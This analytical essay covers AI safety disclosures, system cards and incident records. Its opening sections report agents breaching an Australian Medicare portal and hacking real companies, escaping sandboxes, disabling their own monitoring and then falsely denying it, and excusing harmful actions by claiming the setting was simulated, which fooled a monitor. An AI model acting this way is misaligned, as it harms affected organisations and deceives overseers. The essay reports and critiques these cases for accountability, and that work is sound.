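By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

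At the time of the breach, OpenAI's flagship card was the GPT-5.5 card from April. In its introduction, OpenAI wrote that it had designed the safeguards to reduce misuse while keeping legitimate uses. Such safeguards are aimed at people who want to do harm, and they offer little protection if the agent itself goes too far. This emphasis on misuse does not show that OpenAI overlooked the danger from the agent, since the introduction is only part of the card and OpenAI has tested models for misalignment since Codex in 2021.

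The emphasis had shifted by September. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would monitor the model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let the model use software tools, which would take significant computing power. "Misaligned behaviour" is nearly as broad a warning as "could be misused" and deserves little credit as a forecast on its own, but the monitoring was a specific response. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

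Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, and both developers confirmed it. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Since 2025, Google's framework had covered the risk that people would use a model for cyberattacks and the risk that a model would interfere with its operators' ability to direct it or shut it down. A model that attacks the wrong company while doing its assigned exercise doesn't fit well into either category.

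In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a closed environment, whereas in Anthropic's case Claude used a connection that somebody had left open. That difference matters for the score. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity the same summer, and a high rating in a system card is in effect a warning that the model might be able to escape. It was easy to overlook that this warning also applied to the company's own test systems.

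### Tests added after the incidents

Companies soon turned the failures into new tests. Anthropic had not tracked biased reasoning closely before the incidents, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. OpenAI's October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna has a category for whether a model obeys restrictions. In the November card, the company wrote that it had strengthened its internal security against both malicious people and "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior".

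The early results are better but not reassuring. In Anthropic's simulation of the exercise that led to the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In separate tests on ordinary programming tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its closed environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

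The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model that attacks a company because it knows the company is fake might not attack a real one. But Mythos 5 also justified its actions by saying that its environment was simulated, and it was wrong. Anthropic says it is cautious about applying such results to the real world, and that its tests probably still have other gaps.

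Some of the changes apply to the people who run the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to keep exercises off the internet by default, to confirm before each one that the environment is sealed, and to check that the task can be solved. It also asks that prompts give instructions ("do not use the internet") rather than make claims that might be false ("you have no internet access"). The UK institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

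These are sensible precautions, but the system card format of early 2026 gave companies no reason to publish them. The cards described the model, and the companies' test systems were not part of the product. The August Risk Report does list a page on closing off models during training and evaluation.

### Whether detailed cards made the failures recognisable

Anthropic argues that the incidents were more severe versions of problems already described in its system cards, not a new kind of misalignment. On this view, the cards were useful because staff already had names and tests for recklessness and excuse-making. They could therefore compare the incidents with earlier cases, say how much worse they were and look for a cause in training.

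Anthropic's earlier study of its models' conduct may have kept it from accepting the first explanation, a misconfigured test. Within two months it replaced that explanation and published the evidence against it. It also published a lightly redacted record of the Mythos 5 incident for others to analyse, but withheld the other records to protect the organisations affected.

But the cards did not help anyone find the incidents. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and Anthropic's first search missed a case. The cards also did not prevent the July misreading, even though the company behind it had been publishing evidence of the same two failings for months. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

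For example, one of its monitors, meant to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness in records of a model's work, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the actions, the share rose to about 50%.

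Outsiders have had a harder time judging any of this, because the companies decide what to release. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar listed questions that it said Anthropic had not fully answered. These included whether anyone had warned the company of such an incident, how close a model had come to obtaining money, and whether the first three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic has since discovered the January attack, so they were not.

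## What release reports leave out, and the reasons developers give

Few safety frameworks cover bias, energy use or the treatment of the people who label training data, so companies can leave these subjects out of their release reports. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for seven such subjects in 186 release reports from more than 50 developers. Each subject was missing from at least half of the reports.

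### How the study scored reports

Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues searched developers' websites for technical reports, model cards, system cards, blog posts and press releases. They counted everything a developer published at a model's launch as one report. They also collected 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models). Of these, 211 came from outsiders alone and 17 from developers alone. In the other 20, a developer compared its own model with other companies' models.

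Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research then scored the reports from 0 to 3 in each category. The table gives invented examples for each score.

| Score | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | "Our model can exhibit bias" | The type of chip used and how long it ran |
| 2 | A score on a named benchmark | A figure for carbon emissions, with no explanation |
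| 3 | The score, with the test data, the method and its limits | The figure, with the calculation behind it |

A score of 0 means the developer omitted the risk, 1 usually means it named the risk, and 2 or 3 means it tested for the risk. Points are easier to earn on the environment, where a list of chips earns one even if the developer never mentions emissions. The scale also measures how detailed a report is, not how good the tests were, so a thorough description of a poor test earns a 3. The scoring seems reliable, since two people who independently scored the same 390 items agreed exactly on 85% of them.

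### The seven categories

The last column below, derived from the study's quarterly averages, excludes zeros to show how much detail developers gave when they covered a subject at all.

| Category | Release reports that omitted it | Average score in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 1.5 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 1.6 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 2.1 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 2.0 |
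| Environmental cost | 59% | 1.6 |
| Financial cost of the model | 54% | 1.2 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.8 |

"Labour" here means the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8%) covered these conditions. Reuel and colleagues excluded job losses from AI because they depend on how people use a model, so the study can't show how often developers discuss them.

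Google had the highest average across all seven categories, at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. At least ten developers, including Tencent and xAI, scored zero in every category. Anthropic's average is surprisingly low for a company that writes such long cards, partly because its nine reports in the study contained nothing on environmental impact or labour.

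In the study, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators averaged 2.64, but the comparison is unfair to the developers. Reuel and colleagues scored every release report in all seven categories, but they found outside papers by searching for each category by name. An academic paper on bias was therefore counted under bias and not marked down for ignoring energy use. The researchers also kept only outside papers that had passed peer review, which normally requires a description of methods.

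The 0.77 apparently includes reports published after release, because the quarterly averages for release reports alone work out to 0.56. Without the zeros, release reports average about 1.7, which removes roughly half of the gap. The rest of the gap is probably real. Developers often publish a benchmark score without saying how they ran the test, so the score is of little use to readers.

Outsiders can't fill every gap. The dataset has 465 outside results on bias and 1,388 on sensitive content, but none on labour, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Reuel and colleagues write that developers report less than outsiders in all seven categories, but this can be true of only six, since there is no outside evidence on labour. Developers sometimes add information later. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it, when many customers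 had already chosen their model.

### What changed between 2022 and 2025

Weighting the quarterly averages by the number of reports gives these yearly scores:

| Year | Reports | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Labour | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
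| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Reuel and colleagues found that environmental reporting fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Release reports scored an average of 1.07 on the environment up to that point and 0.48 afterward. But the yearly figures suggest that much of the fall had already happened by then.

The average can also fall even if no company changes what it reports. The number of reports more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, and if the newcomers wrote little about social impact, their reports would have lowered the average. Comparing reports from the same company avoids this problem. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but its latest release in the study mentioned such tests only vaguely. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

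The decline in reporting on bias may not have lasted. In the third quarter of 2025 the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, its highest since early 2023. Only 11 reports came out that quarter, so a few thorough ones could account for the rise. The environment score fell further, to 0.18, and the labour score stayed at zero.

The leading companies almost certainly write more about risk overall than they used to, because their system cards now cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at length. Those dangers were outside the study's scope, so Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with organisations such as METR. Little of the added text is about the subjects the study did cover.

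### Why developers leave subjects out

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people, all anonymous, about these gaps. Five worked at companies, two at non-profit developers, two at universities and one at a civil society group.

An employee who worked on model design said that bias gets reasonable attention but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another company employee called the environment a touchy subject and said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Both describe companies that know about the subject and would rather not discuss it. Google's reviewers had to ask authors to delete sentences in 2020, but a company can avoid having results to delete by not running the tests.

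Concern about reputation can also lead companies to test more. The model designer said that developers evaluate sensitive content very intensively, especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic. A university researcher said that companies worry about toxic output as part of corporate risk management, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to their reputation. This fits the scores, in which developers omitted sensitive content less than any other category. Anyone can publicize a racist reply by posting a screenshot, whereas unequal performance, such as more mistakes in Swahili than in English, rarely makes the news.

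Several interviewees blamed the omissions on a lack of accepted tests. The same university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and that there are "no evals" for it, and a company evaluator said that designing new ones takes a very long time. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single score, but a weaker reason to report nothing. OpenAI tested GPT-3 for gender, racial and religious bias in 2020, and outsiders have since published hundreds of results. Reporting on labour hardly requires a test, because a company could state how many people it hired, in which countries and at what pay.

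Emissions from energy use are hard to calculate exactly because they depend on where the electricity comes from, and some computing providers won't tell customers even the postcode of a data centre. But Meta averaged 2.75 out of 3 for environmental cost, so a useful estimate was evidently possible.

The model designer said more generally that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Recent events support the point about regulation. Anthropic is working with the carbon accounting company Watershed to measure its carbon footprint and comply with a Californian disclosure law, according to Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026). OpenAI is preparing for the same law's deadline with its data centre partners. Anthropic's figure will cover the whole company, so readers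 may still not learn how much energy a particular model used.

The interviews are only weak evidence. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and then through those participants' contacts. They showed participants charts of the trends before asking for an explanation, which invites people to explain a decline they may not have noticed. Five employees can't represent more than 50 developers. But people have little reason to invent an unflattering account of their own industry, so the remarks about politics and appearances are more credible than the complaints about missing tests.

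### More about safety, little about ethics

Company language has changed along with the contents of the reports. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe", "safety" and similar words appeared 121 times in 2019 and 687 times in 2024. "Ethics" and its variants appeared in only 16 of the articles. The article that used them most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose job title at Uber had included the word. Across all the articles, "ethics" and its variants never appeared more than seven times in a year.

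Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics, but their counts show only that talk of safety grew enormously while talk of ethics remained as rare as it had always been. The totals aren't adjusted for the number of articles, so part of the growth may just be due to OpenAI publishing more. The count for "ethics" also misses articles that discuss an ethical problem without using the word, as a report on a test for racial bias might.

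The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, where 31 of 180 used it. Two of the three publications that used it most had co-authors from outside the company, which suggests that the subject comes up because of outside colleagues or academic readers.

Research conferences show a similar change on a much larger scale. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

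That contrast partly follows from the definitions. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination and loss of privacy, while the definition of safety centred on misuse, misalignment and catastrophes. A paper on racist output would therefore tend to count as ethics, whatever its authors called it. The definitions do not explain the growth of safety research as easily, and that growth probably makes the tests in system cards easier to produce. Companies can borrow methods researchers have already developed, and far more of these exist for misalignment now than in 2020.

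### The transparency index and newer cards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies. Their average score was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. All 13 companies shared little or no information about the environmental or societal impact of their models.

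The average fell partly because the test became harder. Stanford CRFM's team added new indicators, raised the standard for several old ones and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic (*A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). A company that submits its own report can point to information that outsiders might miss.

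The finding on environmental and societal impact doesn't depend on a comparison with earlier years, and it agrees with the scores from the 186 reports. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because at least one researcher, Kevin Klyman, worked on both projects.

Neither project covers 2026, but Free Systems' *Model Cards* does. It is a set of trading cards for comparing models' safety evidence and finding gaps in their documents. It covers 28 models from nine companies, released between April 2025 and September 2026. These include xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both from August 2026, but 16 of the 28 come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The set is therefore a better guide to the best-known models than to those from the many smaller developers in the earlier study, and it can't show whether the average report has improved.

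### What Anthropic told investors

A company usually faces no penalty for omitting a risk from a system card, but it can be sued for omitting one from a share prospectus, because American law requires companies that sell shares to disclose serious risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, therefore shows what the company writes about risk under legal pressure.

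Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They run to about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used in its own filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

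Anthropic warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported. It also tells investors that:

- its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline;
- misaligned models could undermine its safety research, because they now do a growing share of it;
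- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe;
- AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries.

Misalignment and misuse also fill much of Anthropic's system cards, where the company reports test results as well as warnings. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the dangers that its two safety policies cover, but not AI's effect on the distribution of wealth. Anthropic therefore named the concentration of wealth as a risk when addressing investors, but did not make model releases depend on it.

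The State of AI, a website, argues that the filing deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings because a prospectus carries legal liability, whereas talking about existential risk had done the company little harm and even helped its brand. But a long list of risks is weak evidence that a company is being candid. Liability also encourages companies to list every danger their lawyers can think of, because investors can hardly complain about a risk they were told of.

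Critics found the filing evasive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and played down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company wrote little about risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. A prospectus is meant to cover harms that could reduce the value of the shares, and many harms to other people never do. Allmendinger and colleagues compared companies' filings with recorded incidents and found that legal liability doesn't guarantee good coverage even of harms that have already occurred.

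A prospectus from earlier in 2026 by SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a clearer case of a company telling investors about something its release reports left out. It warned that Grok's "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might damage SpaceX's reputation or provoke a backlash from users and advertisers, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would-be investors about AI backlash*. The three xAI release reports that Reuel and colleagues scored in 2025 had nothing on sensitive content. Grok had already produced such images on a large scale by January 2026, so the warning was not a prediction. The prospectus also described the harm as a loss of users and advertisers rather than as harm to the people in the pictures.

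## Risks in model cards compared with recorded incidents

A few large companies publish prospectuses and long system cards. Universities, start-ups and individuals publish hundreds of thousands of other models on Hugging Face, with a short model card or no documentation. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao and colleagues collected every model card on the site in July 2024 and compared the risks in them with recorded incidents. Misuse made up about 4% of the risks that developers mentioned but 22% of the incidents. The gap is probably real, although part of it comes from how the comparison works.

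### Blank and copied risk sections

The researchers searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethics, misuse and safety. Very few cards had anything useful in them.

| Hugging Face in July 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 765,973 |
| Models with a model card | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section | 64,116 |
| Cards with actual information on risks | 9,668 |
| Cards left after removing duplicate risk sections | 2,672 |

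Only 14% of the cards had a risk section, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Most of the duplicates were blank forms; in 52,983 cards, the developer had not replaced Hugging Face's standard text asking for details of the model's risks. About 2% of all the cards contained real information on risks, and at least 70% of those repeated another card's section.

Copying a warning can be reasonable. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a paper by an overlapping team, gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model derived from the older BERT. The two models have similar gender and racial biases, so they can carry much the same warning. But a copied section can't describe a risk that only the new model has.

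In October 2022, the site had 32,111 model cards. About 17% had a risk section, and at least 13% had one with real information in it. By 2024, the number of cards had grown fourteenfold. The share with a risk section had fallen only slightly, but the share with real information in that section had fallen to 2%. Many of the new developers apparently uploaded the standard form without filling it in.

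The completed sections varied a lot in quality. Some developers wrote only that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", while others named specific problems, such as "biases toward anime female characters".

### The comparison

Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase, and its results matched their own reading of 50 cards 90% of the time. GPT-4o then sorted each risk into one of the seven MIT domains three times, and the researchers kept an answer only if it came up at least twice. The results matched the researchers' own for 84% of the 50 risks they had sorted by hand.

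They also tested the method on the MIT repository's own risks, which people had already sorted, and GPT-4o was right 83% of the time. Its most common error was putting other risks under misuse. This error can't explain why misuse is so rare in the model cards, but it may have inflated misuse's share of the incidents.

The incidents were the 869 entries in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. The MIT repository, which then listed 967 risks from 43 frameworks, represented researchers' views.

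| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents | Developers' share ÷ incidents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | Not stated | 27% | 1.6 |
| AI system failures and limitations | 37% | Not stated | 24% | 1.5 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | 0.8 |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% | 0.18 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | 0.4 |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% | 0.3 |
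| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% | Under 0.5 |

The ratio of a risk's share of developers' mentions to its share of incidents is 4/22, or about 0.18, for malicious use and 44/27, or about 1.6, for discrimination and toxicity. These ratios compare relative attention, not the accuracy of predictions, so they don't show that developers foresaw 18% of misuse or worried too much about bias.

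Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15 of the 22 percentage points for malicious use, and disinformation and surveillance account for the other 7. The fraud category also includes students who cheat with AI and people who make humiliating or sexual images of others, according to the definitions on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page.

Researchers gave misuse 17% of their attention, much closer to its share of incidents than the developers' figure. They gave the first two domains together about 40%, compared with the developers' 81%. They gave socioeconomic and environmental harm 18%, far more than its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this as foresight, but incident databases capture slow harms too poorly to confirm or refute that. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to sort the same database, shows at most three socioeconomic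 and environmental incidents in any year.

### How much of the gap is real

The shares in each column add up to 100%, so every extra mention of bias lowers the share for misuse, even if developers mention misuse as often as before. Extra mentions of system failures also lower it, and the share for system failures is inflated because the researchers counted sections on limitations as well as risks. The study counts a note that a model handles long texts badly as a risk, but that weakness is unlikely to cause an incident.

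Leaving those two domains out of both columns raises misuse to 21% of developers' remaining mentions and 45% of the remaining incidents. The ratio of the two shares rises from 0.18 to about 0.47, so the gap narrows considerably but doesn't close. Comparing misuse only with misinformation avoids the problem and still shows a gap. Developers mentioned misinformation two and a half times as often as misuse, but the incident database contains more misuse than misinformation.

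Copied text could also distort the comparison. Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risk, which use only 3,588 different wordings, so a section that 500 developers copied counts 500 times. They kept the repeats because they reasoned that the other two sources also contain repeated risks and harms. They report the same shares for misuse, bias and system failures in their final catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks, so copying made little difference to these shares unless both sets of figures come from the same data.

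A more serious problem is that the cards and the incidents mostly concern different kinds of AI. Someone who uploads a program for sorting customer reviews, for example, has little reason to warn about deepfakes. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, and only 17% of the risks in the catalogue involve output other than text. The systems most often involved in incidents make deepfake videos, and generators of images, voices and video now account for around half of the reports, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository.

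The study also gives every developer equal weight. In the set of 2,672 cards, the most popular tenth of the models averaged nearly 1.2 million downloads and the rest about 500, according to figures in Rao and colleagues' RiskRAG paper. The popular models had longer risk sections. Models that companies keep on their own servers, such as GPT-4o, are missing, and their system cards usually cover misuse at length. The 4% figure therefore reflects what a typical Hugging Face contributor writes, and cards for major releases may be quite different.

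Because the incidents come from the news, the database also captures deepfake scams more readily than less visible discrimination. Underreporting may therefore explain part of the apparent excess of warnings about bias.

Even a perfect match between the columns would not show that any card predicted a specific harm. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". GPT-4o put this warning in the same domain as an incident in which criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The warning doesn't mention criminals, immigrants or money, so it was no better a prediction of this incident than a warning that the model "could be misused".

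Most of the 869 incidents probably happened before July 2024, when the researchers collected the cards, so developers could have read about many of them. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether developers paid attention to known harms. This makes the low figure for misuse look worse, because misuse cases were already in the news and would have met even the lenient test that Hecht and colleagues proposed in 2018.

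### Why developers rarely mention misuse

Rao and colleagues argue that misuse depends on unpredictable human behaviour, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and even harder for developers. Developers build and test models, so they notice when a model fails on certain dialects or repeats a stereotype, but they don't usually see what people do with it after downloading it. OpenAI could watch how people used GPT-3 and was still surprised by the misuse it found. Someone who publishes a model on Hugging Face has far less information about how people use it.

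This explains vague warnings well, but it doesn't fully explain missing ones. The MIT frameworks also come from researchers who don't watch users, yet 17% of the risks they list concern misuse. A developer can know that a model copies voices or makes realistic faces without observing any users, and can fairly easily work out the possible abuses from that. Rao and colleagues partly accept this point, calling the neglect of misuse and privacy "especially puzzling" because both are closely tied to a model's design and data.

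The form of the model card may partly explain which risks developers mention. In their instructions to GPT-4o, the researchers call the relevant part of a card the "Risks, Bias and Limitations" section, and bias and limitations were the two subjects developers covered most, together making up 81% of mentions. Authors at NeurIPS and the music conferences also wrote mostly about what the organisers had asked for. If Hugging Face asked "Who might use this model to hurt someone, and how?", more developers would probably think about misuse, although many would still leave the answer blank.

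Developers may also have been slow to adjust. Misuse rose fourfold as a share of the risks in the catalogue between 2022 and 2024, so it must have started at only about 1%, while the share for misinformation fell by two thirds. Rao and colleagues think misuse rose because of the growth of models that handle images and sound as well as text. Their explanation suggests that developers mention misuse when their model makes it easy to imagine.

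### Incident counts since the study

Misuse has since become a much larger part of the record. The AI Incident Database publishes a separate machine classification of 988 incidents, which puts 283 (29%) under malicious use. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker puts the share at 35% for the whole database and 57% for incidents in 2025. More than three quarters of the misuse cases were in the fraud category.

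Dividing the developers' 4% by these figures gives ratios of 0.14, 0.11 and 0.07. The last ratio is the closest to a test of foresight, because developers wrote the cards before the 2025 incidents happened. But nobody has repeated the study with newer cards, and developers may now write more about misuse than they did in July 2024.

Some of the change also comes from how the incidents were classified. Rao and colleagues put 27% of 869 incidents, or about 235, under discrimination and toxicity. The classification of 988 incidents has only 219 in that domain, so the two methods probably disagree about some of the same cases. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports on its current overview page that its classifier agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative. Malicious use remains the largest domain in its data,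 and people caused about half of all incidents intentionally.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that cases involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that closer media attention to AI explains part of the overall rise. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

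Editors of the AI Incident Database number incidents when they add them, so the numbering can't show how quickly harm is growing in 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 additions between May and July, and by September the numbers had passed 1,690, according to the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. But one of September's additions concerns a police lieutenant in Kansas who was arrested in 2022 for using licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife.

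That case also shows how hard it can be to connect an incident to a model card. The lieutenant misused a finished surveillance product that the police had given him access to. In many scams, nobody knows which model the criminals used. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, so no one can check what the cards of the models involved warned about.

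### Tools that suggest risks from past incidents

Software could point out potential misuse that developers overlook. RiskRAG drafts a risk report from a description of a model. It searches the 2,672 model cards for similar models and 649 entries in the AI Incident Database for related cases. GPT-4o then turns the results into a list of risks, connects each one to a likely use of the model and adds possible safeguards. Risks that have already caused harm rank higher.

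In the first test, Rao and colleagues compared RiskRAG's suggestions with the risks in 215 popular model cards. Using ten similar cards, the tool found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched anything in the card. The match rate was low partly because the cards were incomplete. When the researchers checked the ten most downloaded models by hand, they considered most of the extra risks relevant. For one of Google's text generators, for example, RiskRAG suggested malicious use and made-up facts as risks, while the card had mentioned only bias and harmful content.

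The 75% is also less impressive than it looks, because a tool can score well on this test by repeating what developers usually write, and developers usually leave out misuse. RiskRAG's incident reports could correct this omission, but the test has no separate result for them.

Two user trials of RiskRAG's reports had encouraging results. In the first, 50 AI developers, all men under 40 in the United States, had to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants, and 74% preferred RiskRAG's report to the original model card. In the second, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for work in the media. With RiskRAG's reports, they gave better arguments for their choice and were more cautious.

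*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a newer tool for people planning a product. It ranks 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository by how well they fit the product, using eight features such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. It also compares the wording of the descriptions. For Selzy, an email marketing service, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that compared only the wording suggested an incident in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

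| Test of RiskLens against the simpler program | Comparisons | RiskLens preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 246 | 86.2% |
| Original version, on products from the following 20 months | 150 | 85.3% |
| Version with 13 more features | 245 | 91.4% |

GPT-4o judged all these comparisons and had also rated the examples that Tang and colleagues used to train the ranking, so RiskLens's high scores come from the same model whose ratings it was trained to match. One of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%, which offers some support, but the check was small and not independent. The rise to 91.4% is hard to interpret because the team changed the judge's criteria and the features at the same time.

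The extra features came from a study with 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, who asked about topics such as vulnerable groups, local law and existing safeguards. After using RiskLens, they rated their own plans for assessing risk higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so they might have improved their plans just as much by spending more time thinking about the subject without the tool.

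Neither team tested whether the suggested harms later occurred. A proper test would give the tool only incidents known by a certain date, record what it suggested for products of that time, and check a few years later which harms had occurred. The RiskLens test on later products comes closer to this, but GPT-4o judged only whether a suggestion seemed relevant to a product, and nobody checked whether the product later caused harm.

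These tools could still fill in many of the blank forms on Hugging Face, and they would list fraud and sexual deepfakes more often than developers do. They might also create a new kind of boilerplate if thousands of developers accept a generated list without reading it. A tool that searches old incidents would help little with a harm that has no precedent. Before July 2026, for example, it would have found no public report of Claude attacking a real company during a security exercise.
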